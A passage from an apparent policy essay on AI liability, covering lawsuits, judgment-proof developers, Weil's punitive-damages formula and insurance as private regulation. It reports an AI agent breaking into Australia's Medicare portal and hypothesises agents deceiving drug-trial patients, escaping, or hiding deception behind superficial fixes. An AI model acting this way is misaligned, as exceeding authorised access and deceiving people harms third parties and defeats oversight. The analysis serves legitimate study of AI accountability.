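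Publicity can also push companies to change without a lawsuit. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Within weeks, Meta said it would train the chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. After the Canadian school shooting in February 2026, and two months before the seven families sued, OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would refer threatening users to the police more often.

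The threat of enforcement seems to have affected even companies that had not been sued. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) notes that some had begun to change their practices to prepare for possible investigations. But almost all these changes protect the companies' own users, and few besides the referrals to the police would help anyone else.

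### When an agent harms a stranger

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

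If nobody can establish a claim, the victims of such a breach bear the losses themselves. Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue for a serious invasion of privacy without proving damage, but only if the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly. It would be hard to show that OpenAI intended its agent to break in, but a patient might be able to show recklessness if the company knew that its agents did such things and deployed them anyway.

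A negligence claim requires actual damage, and courts are wary of compensating strangers for purely financial losses, such as the cost of checking a database after a break-in. The three months of silence add another difficulty, because people cannot sue over a breach they have not heard about.

A developer might also argue that the agent acted on its own. Air Canada tried a version of this argument and lost. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

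Iowa may be the first to test some of this in court. Its complaint against OpenAI includes a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents. In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would remove the need to prove what the company intended. But it has only one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

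Even under that rule, OpenAI would have owed little for the Medicare breach if the damage was as minor as the prime minister thought. The same failure in a system that controls hospital equipment could have killed people, and compensation for the actual damage doesn't reflect that risk.

### From liability to reporting in California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at such dangers, but it did not become law. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or cyberattacks costing at least $500 million. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

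Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered large models even when people used them for harmless purposes, but left out smaller models that could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called the first bill "more of a liability-focused bill" and the second "more focused on transparency" (quoted in Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025).

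SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, even for a violation connected with a disaster that kills more than 50 people. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The cap does not limit the damages that victims can seek under ordinary law.

The law also prohibits large developers from disregarding their own published safety frameworks. This gives the state some power to enforce promises that previously depended on a company's board. But a developer can still withdraw a promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with an explanation.

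Schwarcz and Wolff think California was right to put reporting first. They argue that nobody yet has good data on how often AI systems cause harm or which safeguards work, and that stricter liability could lead companies to hire lawyers and adopt symbolic safeguards. Reports would also help victims, who need evidence to sue. A $1 million fine may not be enough to get companies to report honestly, since an honest report could expose them to much larger claims.

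### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone further to make it easier to sue. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property or data, without proving that the maker was careless. Bystanders can claim as well as customers. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms of service.

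The directive therefore removes or lowers several of the obstacles that American families face, but it may leave one in place, because its preamble treats software as a product and excludes information. In 2021 the EU's highest court heard the case of a woman who had followed an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave a horseradish poultice on her skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. European judges will have to decide whether a chatbot that gives the same advice is defective software or a source of wrong information.

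The new rules also do not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy, so they would not have helped most patients if the Medicare breach had happened in Europe. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over careless use of AI, including for some of these harms. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's carelessness caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

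### Bills to open and close the courts

American politicians disagree about what to do. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products nationwide and restrict contract terms that limit liability. The act would settle by statute whether AI systems are products, a question Conway had to decide herself.

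Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, had proposed partial immunity for AI developers three months earlier. Her RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI, if the developer publishes how the model works and its limits. Reckless developers would get no protection. Lummis argued that professionals should remain responsible for the advice they give, and that developers need predictable rules to innovate. Leaving responsibility with a doctor makes sense when the doctor can spot the mistake. If only the developer could have found it, the bill would remove liability from the one party able to prevent the harm, although doctors who still faced lawsuits would have reason to choose safer tools.

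Wired reported in April 2026 that an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield frontier AI developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in damage, as long as they had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Under such a law, a developer that was careless but not reckless could owe compensation for an accident that seriously injured 99 people but not for one that seriously injured 100. OpenAI supported the bill, saying that this approach reduces serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology, and helps avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it.

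## Harm larger than a company can pay for

The Illinois bill would protect developers from claims over the largest disasters. Even without such a law, many victims of a disaster on that scale might go unpaid, because the developer would run out of money. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company cannot lose more than it owns, so harm beyond that amount gives it no further reason to be careful.

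Suppose the developer in the earlier precaution table has only $200 million in assets. An accident would still do $1,000 million of damage, and this time every victim sues and wins. If the developer spends nothing on precaution, it has a 10% chance of losing its $200 million, an expected cost of $20 million. If it spends the ideal $45 million, the risk falls to 2%, but its expected cost rises to $49 million. So it spends nothing, just as it did when only one accident in five led to payment. A court could correct the incentive in that case by multiplying the damages by five, but that wouldn't work here because the developer could still pay only $200 million of a $5,000 million award.

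How much the developer needs to own before it takes proper care depends on the liability rule:

| Developer's assets | Spending on precaution under strict liability | Spending under negligence, $45 million required |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0 | 0 |
| $600 million | $20 million | $45 million |
| $900 million | $45 million | $45 million |

Negligence works better than strict liability for a company that can pay for much of the harm but not all of it, as it does when some victims never sue. Shavell found that negligence has this advantage in general. Neither rule has much effect on a company whose assets are tiny compared with the harm.

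Such a company will also take on projects it should not. A model that would earn $50 million is not worth releasing at any level of precaution in the table, because the lowest total cost is $65 million. But the company with $200 million would release it with no precautions and expect to make $30 million. It also would not willingly insure itself in full, because a fair premium at that level of risk would be $100 million, most of it to cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

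Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof by putting dangerous work into a small firm with few assets. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had raised the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

### Asbestos

Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, was still solvent when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. Its net worth was about $1.1 billion, but about 16,500 people were suing it, and it expected claims to cost at least $2 billion eventually. Under the reorganisation, a trust took over the claims in 1988. The company and its insurers funded the trust, which also received a large block of the company's shares.

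The trust paid the first claims in full and ran short of money within about two years. Since 1995 it has paid between 5% and 10% of the value it assigns to each claim, and in recent years it has paid 5.1%. For mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, the standard value is $350,000, so a patient receives $17,850. Many victims can also claim from other asbestos companies or their trusts, but most of the harm attributed to Johns-Manville remains uncompensated.

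The case is better evidence of how limited assets affect victims than of how they affect a company's decisions. In 1935 the company's chief lawyer wrote that asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, should get as little publicity as possible. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, and American workers had little success suing manufacturers until a federal appeal court ruled for an insulation worker in 1973. Executives who kept quiet in the 1930s probably expected hardly any claims, so they had no need to count on bankruptcy to limit the bill.

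### Character.AI

Character.AI was far smaller when it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. The winning bid for its platform, brand and AI models was worth just over $32 million, and Disney bid another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for some of the company's own legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Only $24.7 million of the winning bid for the platform was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). A court had yet to approve the sale in early December.

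The lawsuits were only one cause of the bankruptcy, perhaps not the main one, and the company might have failed without them. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, reports that the company had significant legal fees but also spent far more on running its chatbots than it earned from them.

Because the terms of January's settlements are secret, the public does not know how much the families received, how much of it came from Google, or whether Character.AI had paid its share before the bankruptcy. People with new claims are in a worse position, because under American law a bankrupt company generally has to pay secured lenders and the costs of the case before it pays people it has injured. Nine verdicts the size of the $6 million one against Meta and YouTube would total more than the two winning bids combined.

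In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and much of that money went to buying out the company's investors. The deal came six months after Sewell Setzer's death and two months before his mother sued. There is no sign that the deal was meant to avoid claims like hers, but it is hard for victims to recover money that has gone to shareholders. This is one reason Judge Conway's decision to let her keep Google in the case mattered so much.

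Character.AI still had some incentive to be careful despite its thin finances. It changed its product for minors several times while it was losing money. Even a company with few assets for a court to seize has a reason to avoid harm if it wants to stay in business.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic is far richer, but it told investors that it too might face losses beyond its insurance. In its October 2026 prospectus, it warned that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".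 Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. It does show investors that they, rather than an insurer, might bear much of the loss.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance has already failed to fully cover a smaller loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic settled for about $3,000 per book. American law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the theoretical maximum was about $75 billion, far more than Anthropic could have paid in 2025. A jury would probably have awarded much less, and it is impossible to tell whether the company's limited means lowered the settlement.

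Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses with no upper limit. Such promises are riskier for an AI developer than for most suppliers, because a fault in one model can affect all its users at once. In a disaster, businesses holding these promises might also compete with injured strangers for the same money.

Whatever the company and its insurers cannot pay falls on the victims or on taxpayers. Governments often cover losses from nuclear accidents that exceed private insurance limits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) questions whether governments could justify doing the same for AI, whose public benefit is less clear than that of vaccination or renewable energy.

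### Whether the largest developers could pay

Trout found that the judgment-proof problem matters less for the leading developers than most writers on AI liability assume. He had earlier argued that it was the industry's main distortion, and he writes that the new conclusion surprised him. The finding also weakens the standard argument for buying the insurance his employer sells.

Trout began with the largest loss that commercial insurers could cover. Airlines and nuclear operators buy some of the biggest liability policies, which pay out a few billion dollars each. Some companies hold several, but Trout found none with more than about $20 billion in total cover. He then asked which AI developers could pay $20 billion themselves.

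Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly have paid for such a disaster, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Musk's company xAI had little revenue, but its owner was worth about $374 billion. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, with yearly revenue of roughly $30 million and $100 million, would probably have gone bankrupt. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both losing money in mid-2025. Their survival after a disaster would have depended on whether investors put in more money or withdrew.

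Anthropic's finances have since changed. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. A $20 billion bill would take about 8% of the roughly $250 billion the company has after its share sales, although much of that money is already committed to computing.

Trout's second reason for playing down the problem is that Shavell's model assumes a company cares only about the assets it has now, but in bankruptcy its owners would also lose future profits and its founders would lose control. He does not think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. The race for market share and the founders' overconfidence seem to him at least as important.

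His estimate is convincing for accidents of up to $20 billion. But he chose that figure because insurers could cover it, not as a limit on the damage AI could do. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, and a pandemic started with the help of AI could be as costly. A company with $250 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay only 2.5% of it. In a disaster of that size, even the richest developer could pay a smaller share of the damage than the $200 million company in the example, which could pay 20% of the damage it caused.

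### Charging for a disaster before it happens

Weil's proposal is meant for harm on this scale. Since nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, he wants courts to charge developers for the risk when a related but smaller accident comes to trial. After a break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, he would have the court add punitive damages for the harm the same agent could have done in a more dangerous system.

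Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, and the developer would never pay more than a small part of it. The same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident, which the developer could pay for. If a court awarded $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, 200 times the compensation, the developer's expected punitive payment would be $1 billion, equal to the expected harm from the disaster.

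Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for the punitive damages in one case:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, $1 billion in the example. CP is the victim's compensation, $50 million. CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected, which is $5 million because there was a 10% chance of $50 million in harm. The first fraction, CP/CT, is therefore 10.

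The second fraction adjusts for how closely the accident is related to the disaster. EP measures how far precautions against this accident would also reduce the larger risk. It is 1 if halving the expected harm from the accident would also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if it would cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average EP for all the accidents the developer might have to pay for. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial deceives patients into taking part, and some fall ill. Such deception suggests a flaw that could have far worse results elsewhere, so this case would account for a large share of the punitive damages.

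Suppose the model could cause two kinds of accident, each with a 10% chance of doing $50 million of damage. One involves deception and has an EP of 1, and the other is an ordinary mistake with an EP of 0.2. The award would be about $8.3 billion for the deception and about $1.7 billion for the mistake. The expected payment is still $1 billion, but the developer could now avoid most of it by preventing deception.

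Weil's suggestion that a jury find CT by estimating how much compensable harm the system had actually done could make the award too low. After the single accident in the first example, the jury would set CT at $50 million instead of $5 million, and the award would fall to $1 billion. The developer would have only a 10% chance of paying it, so its expected payment would be $100 million, a tenth of the risk it had created. To correct for this, the jury would also have to estimate how likely the accident had been.

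The formula also produces no punitive damages when nobody suffers compensable harm, because CP is then zero. A developer whose agent escaped but was caught before causing such harm would owe none, even if the escape revealed a serious danger.

### Constitutional limits

A punitive award of 200 times the compensation would probably not survive in an American court today. The Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive damages violate the constitutional right to due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it rejected a $2 million award to a man who had lost $4,000 because BMW had not told him his new car had been repainted. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation and said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be acceptable. At nine times the compensation, the award in Weil's scheme would be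 $450 million. With a 10% chance of having to pay it, the developer's expected cost would be $45 million, less than 5% of the expected harm.

The US Supreme Court has sometimes considered potential harm as well as actual harm when reviewing punitive damages. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the other side millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include almost everyone harmed in a $10 trillion disaster.

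Besides dropping the requirement of malice or recklessness, courts would have to base punitive damages on a catastrophe that never occurred, which they have no practice of doing. Weil accepts that this is a lot to ask of judges and thinks legislatures are more likely to make the change. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the full academic version of his proposal, also suggests that legislators divert part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. That would avoid giving one injured person $10 billion, but the developer would still pay the same amount and could raise the same constitutional objection.

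### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

Weil wants juries to base N on model evaluations, which test what a model can do and tends to do. For each way a model could cause a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model can do it and the chance that it would if it could. If both chances are 1%, the risk is 1 in 10,000. The sum of these risks is a minimum, because evaluators will not have thought of every way a model could cause a catastrophe.

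The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable person could have seen it when the developer trained or released the model, without raising its estimate because an accident happened later. That is hard after weeks of hearing about the accident, and experts would give the jury very different figures. In the example, the award would be $1 trillion if the chance of disaster was 1 in 100, but $10 million, a fifth of the compensation, if it was 1 in 10 million.

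In a commentary for LawAI, a research institute, Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of the risk's size, even if nobody states it. This is true, but other policies can work with a less accurate estimate. A regulator deciding whether to require a $10 million test needs to know only whether the test is worth more than it costs. Under Weil's formula, an estimate that is ten times too high makes the award ten times too high. Weil has also argued that juries' mistakes matter little if they average out, but with so few trials and such large sums, mistaken awards might bankrupt a developer before the errors averaged out.

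### Hiding the warning signs

A developer could also respond by preventing the small accident without reducing the larger danger. For example, it might train a model to stop deceiving patients in drug trials but leave it just as willing to deceive people when more is at stake. The public would then face the same larger danger without the small accident that would have warned them of it.

Weil designed the formula to make this unprofitable. If the developer halves the chance of the $50 million accident to 5% but leaves the risk of disaster unchanged, the award doubles to $20 billion and the expected punitive damages remain $1 billion. This works only if the court realises how unlikely the accident had become. If the jury still assumed a 10% chance, the award would stay at $10 billion and the developer would save $500 million in expected punitive damages. Weil concedes that a developer that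 eliminates compensable accidents altogether also escapes the punitive damages.

His other safeguard is to give heavy weight to how closely each accident is related to the disaster. If a superficial fix would have prevented an accident without reducing the larger risk, that accident should carry little of the charge, so the developer would gain little from the fix. But the formula compares each accident only with the average. If superficial fixes would prevent every kind of small accident, all the accidents are equally weakly related to the disaster, the second fraction is 1, and the developer can still avoid the whole charge by making those fixes. A court could refuse punitive damages in such cases, but then nobody would pay for the larger risk.

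Weil also admits that the proposal works poorly if small accidents rarely precede large ones, or if developers do not expect them to. If an AI system behaved well until it could do great harm, courts would have no earlier accidents for which to award damages.

Limited assets also become a problem again when warnings are rare, because the award must be larger when the small accident is less likely. A developer with $250 billion could pay the full award for a $1 billion risk if the small accident had at least a 0.4% chance of happening. A developer with $200 million could not pay it even if the accident were certain. If the accident had a 10% chance of happening, that developer would expect to lose $20 million for creating a $1 billion risk. Weil relies on compulsory insurance for developers like this.

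## Insurers as private regulators

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay premiums in advance to cover harm too large for it to pay for afterwards. It would also give the insurer a financial interest in how careful the developer is, because insurers lose money when their policyholders have accidents. In regulation by insurance, insurers reduce harm through the prices, conditions and inspections they impose. But insurance also creates moral hazard, which can make accidents more likely.

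### What an insurer can do

The developer with $200 million in assets spent nothing on precaution, because most of a $1,000 million loss would fall on its victims. If the law required it to insure the whole loss, a fair premium would equal the expected harm, which depends on how careful the developer is. The table shows the developer's costs, in millions of dollars, when the insurer can observe its precautions and when it cannot.

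| Spending on precaution | Premium if insurer observes care | Total cost | Premium if it cannot | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 120 |
| 45 | 20 | 65 | 100 | 145 |
| 70 | 15 | 85 | 100 | 170 |

If the insurer can observe how much the developer spends on care, the developer spends the ideal $45 million. If the insurer cannot observe this, it has to charge a premium of $100 million, because a developer whose premium is fixed has no reason to spend anything on care. Real insurers can observe care only partially. The developer will spend $45 million only if its premium falls by at least 83 cents for each dollar of expected harm it prevents.

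An insurer that cannot observe how careful a policyholder is can use a deductible, which makes the policyholder pay the first part of any loss. In this example the deductible would have to be about $833 million, which is more than four times what the developer owns, and a company that could afford it would have little insurance left.

Insurers need to examine the companies they cover. They can send inspectors, ask for test results and turn away companies that fall short. They can also make cover conditional on a particular precaution, which is simpler than working out how much to reduce the premium for it.

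Some insurers also pay for safety research. In the earlier example, research costing $30 million would have saved each of five developers $10 million in damages, so none of them would do it alone. One insurer covering all five would save $50 million in claims, so it would have reason to pay for the research. If five competing insurers covered one developer each, each would save only $10 million, and none would have reason to pay for the research alone.

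### The dispute among scholars

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue for insurers as private regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They compare an insurer to a regulator because it must decide which safety measures are worth having, and to a court because it must establish what happened and who caused it. American car insurers crash-tested vehicles long before the federal safety regulator did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags.

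Trout lists several of Ben-Shahar and Logue's reasons why insurers would reduce risk, even though risk creates demand for their product. Once the insurer has fixed the premium, every accident it prevents adds to its profit. Lower risk also lets it offer lower premiums and win customers from its rivals, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They accept that insurers sometimes make their customers safer, but doubt that they do so reliably. An insurer that teaches a factory owner to prevent fires may lose the customer to a rival that can charge a lower premium because it didn't pay for the teaching. Insurers can also profit from covering a dangerous activity, as long as they can predict what it will cost.

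Liability insurance, which pays when the policyholder owes damages to somebody else, has a further problem. The insurer saves money if nobody gets hurt, but also if the people who get hurt lose in court. Trout cites research showing that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on how to avoid lawsuits rather than how to treat their staff better.

Trout tries to work out when each side is right. If customers and courts already make a company careful, insurance can do little good and may do harm. It can help most where companies would otherwise be far too careless, which he thinks is most likely for rare, large accidents that hurt third parties. Whether it helps in practice depends on how hard the insurer works. People in the industry told him that policies worth more than about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Insurers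 that specialise in one industry tend to do better than general ones, and so do mutuals, which their policyholders own. Strict liability also helps, because it leaves insurers less to gain from skilled lawyers.

Trout considers AI a promising case for regulation by insurers. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, stands to benefit from that conclusion, but his theory's predictions can be tested in other industries.

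### Workplaces and fuel tanks

American states began introducing workers' compensation in the 1910s. Under this system, employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of who was at fault, and they nearly always insure against the cost. Insurers base a large employer's premium on its own record of claims, while small employers pay close to the average for their industry.

Around 1990, the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that without workers' compensation, workplace deaths in the United States would rise by at least a fifth and perhaps by a third. About 6,400 Americans a year died at work in the 1980s, so by this estimate workers' compensation saved roughly 1,300 to 2,100 lives a year. Its effect on minor injuries is less clear. The number of claims rises when benefits rise, partly because workers report injuries they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

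The estimate shows that charging employers for workplace deaths can prevent such deaths, but not that insurance prevents more of them than liability alone. An employer that paid every claim itself would have at least as much reason to be careful. Workers' compensation also has advantages that AI insurance lacks. Workplace injuries are frequent, so insurers have plenty of data, and it is usually obvious which employer should pay.

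Leaking fuel tanks offer a better test of what insurers add. Filling stations store petrol underground, and a leak can contaminate drinking water. Many American states set up public funds that paid for the clean-up and charged every station the same fee, however old its tanks were. When Michigan closed its fund, station owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks that were likely to leak. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 in eight years, as owners replaced or closed their worst tanks.

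This supports the idea that premiums can make companies careful, but the insurers could judge risk easily. A tank's risk depends heavily on its age and construction, which anyone can check. Nobody has an equally simple way to tell whether an AI model is dangerous.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely, because a few companies could cause enormous damage and accidents are too rare to give insurers much data. In the 1950s American insurers could offer only $60 million of liability cover per plant, far less than a serious accident might cost. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get the industry started and has extended it several times, most recently to 2065.

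The act now provides compensation in two layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all American reactors, after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments |

Together the layers come to about $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Congress has promised to consider what to do about any damage beyond that. The Fukushima accident cost more than ten times as much, so victims or taxpayers would bear most of the losses from an accident that large.

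The first layer comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that covers only nuclear risks. According to Trout, it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium according to what the inspectors find. The second layer gives every owner a reason to care about the safety of other owners' reactors, since an accident at any of them could cost it $166 million for each reactor it owns. But the owner of a well-run plant owes as much per reactor as the owner of a badly run one, so this layer does not reward owners for running their own plants safely.

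Plant owners also have a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It works closely with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the inspectorate the owners created after Three Mile Island. About every two years, the institute sends each plant a team of specialists, many borrowed from other plants, for around two weeks. The team grades the plant, and the grade affects what the plant pays the mutual. Chief executives also see one another's grades, so a bad one is embarrassing.

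American reactors became much more reliable under this system. The average reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the 2000s. Insurers don't deserve all the credit, because the federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and kept permanent inspectors at each plant. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that insurers can inspect a complicated technology competently, but weaker evidence that they could do so without a strong public regulator.

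### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches and attacks on computer systems, went worse. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited experts to Washington to discuss how to expand the market. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), officials hoped that insurers would learn from their claims which defences worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. They also expected insurers, which renew their policies every year, to keep up with hackers better than any government could.

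The market did grow, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little for security, partly because insurers lacked data. The law required companies to report thefts of personal information but not most other attacks, and companies that could keep an attack quiet usually did. Hackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones.

Insurers also struggled to tell which customers were well protected. Most relied on long questionnaires asking, for example, whether the company encrypted its data. A company could truthfully answer yes even if its encryption was poor. A technical inspection would have been more informative, but insurers feared losing customers to competitors that asked fewer questions. Most insurers set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount.

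Insurers might still have learned from the attacks they paid for, but their own lawyers made this harder. When a policyholder is hacked, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff write that some of these lawyers do not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because people suing the policyholder could use the record as evidence. The lack of a record protects the policyholder in court but prevents the insurer from finding out which safeguards work.

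Insurance claims for ransomware, malicious software that locks a company's files until it pays, surged in 2019 and 2020. Insurers had not expected this, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. That may explain much of the rise in 2020, but claims were already rising in 2019. Insurance may even have encouraged the attackers, since an insured victim finds it easier to pay.

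Trout points out that cyber insurers have nonetheless made money. In 2017, a year with two of the most destructive attacks ever, they paid out about 32 cents for every dollar they collected in premiums. This is compatible with Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism, because an insurer can stay profitable by estimating the total cost of attacks correctly, even if it doesn't know which customers are careless.

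The best counterexample is multi-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity with something besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making it standard. Multi-factor authentication is a single, well-understood measure that an insurer can demand. AI developers have no equivalent yet, because researchers still disagree about which safeguards would make a powerful model safe.

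### Exclusions for generative AI

Many ordinary insurance policies cover harm done by AI because they do not mention it. Insurers call this silent cover, and they dislike it because they have not charged for it. New standard wording that lets them remove it took effect in January 2026. The wording comes from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy language for much of the American market and is a subsidiary of the data company Verisk.

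| Form | Type of policy | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Verisk's general liability exclusions for generative AI are optional, and they define generative AI broadly. The definition includes any system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to Big “I” in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for a single estimate. If the estimate contributes to an accident, the insurer may be able to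 refuse the claim, even though people did the rest of the work.

The insurer W.R. Berkley went further, with an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company might lose its cover because the person suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the injury.

Nobody knows how many insurers have added the new forms to their policies. Joe Lam, the Verisk executive who helped write the forms, said in July that he didn't know, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). More than 60 insurance groups had asked state regulators that year for permission to use AI exclusions, but insurers that get permission don't have to use them. AIG got permission and said it had no current plans to use the exclusions.

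Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 filings of such exclusions by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. The count is of filings rather than insurers, so a company that operates in 40 states may appear 40 times. Regulators have rejected few of the requests. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* quotes a speaker who said that regulators regard the exclusions as a standard way to manage risk.

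The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Frontier developers, by contrast, cannot buy enough insurance. OpenAI had reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million for AI risks by October 2025, a small fraction of what its lawsuits could cost. A large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for established risks such as property and shipping. The main obstacle is that insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times, whereas one faulty model could harm thousands of businesses on the same day.

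### What specialist insurers offer

A few insurers have begun to sell cover that expressly includes AI. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German insurer, has sold policies that pay if an AI system makes more errors than its seller promised. Armilla, a specialist firm, insures companies for up to $25 million against wrong or invented answers, among other failures. Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could harm many customers at once, according to the law firm Buchalter (2026).

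These insurers differ in how closely they inspect their customers. Trout's employer offers up to $50 million of cover, but only to companies that pass an audit against its own safety standard, with new tests every three months. Testudo, another specialist, promised not to burden its customers with "invasive, time-consuming audits". That appeals to buyers, but Schwarcz and Wolff criticised the same approach in cyber insurance. Testudo also decided not to cover companies that develop generative AI, at least at first.

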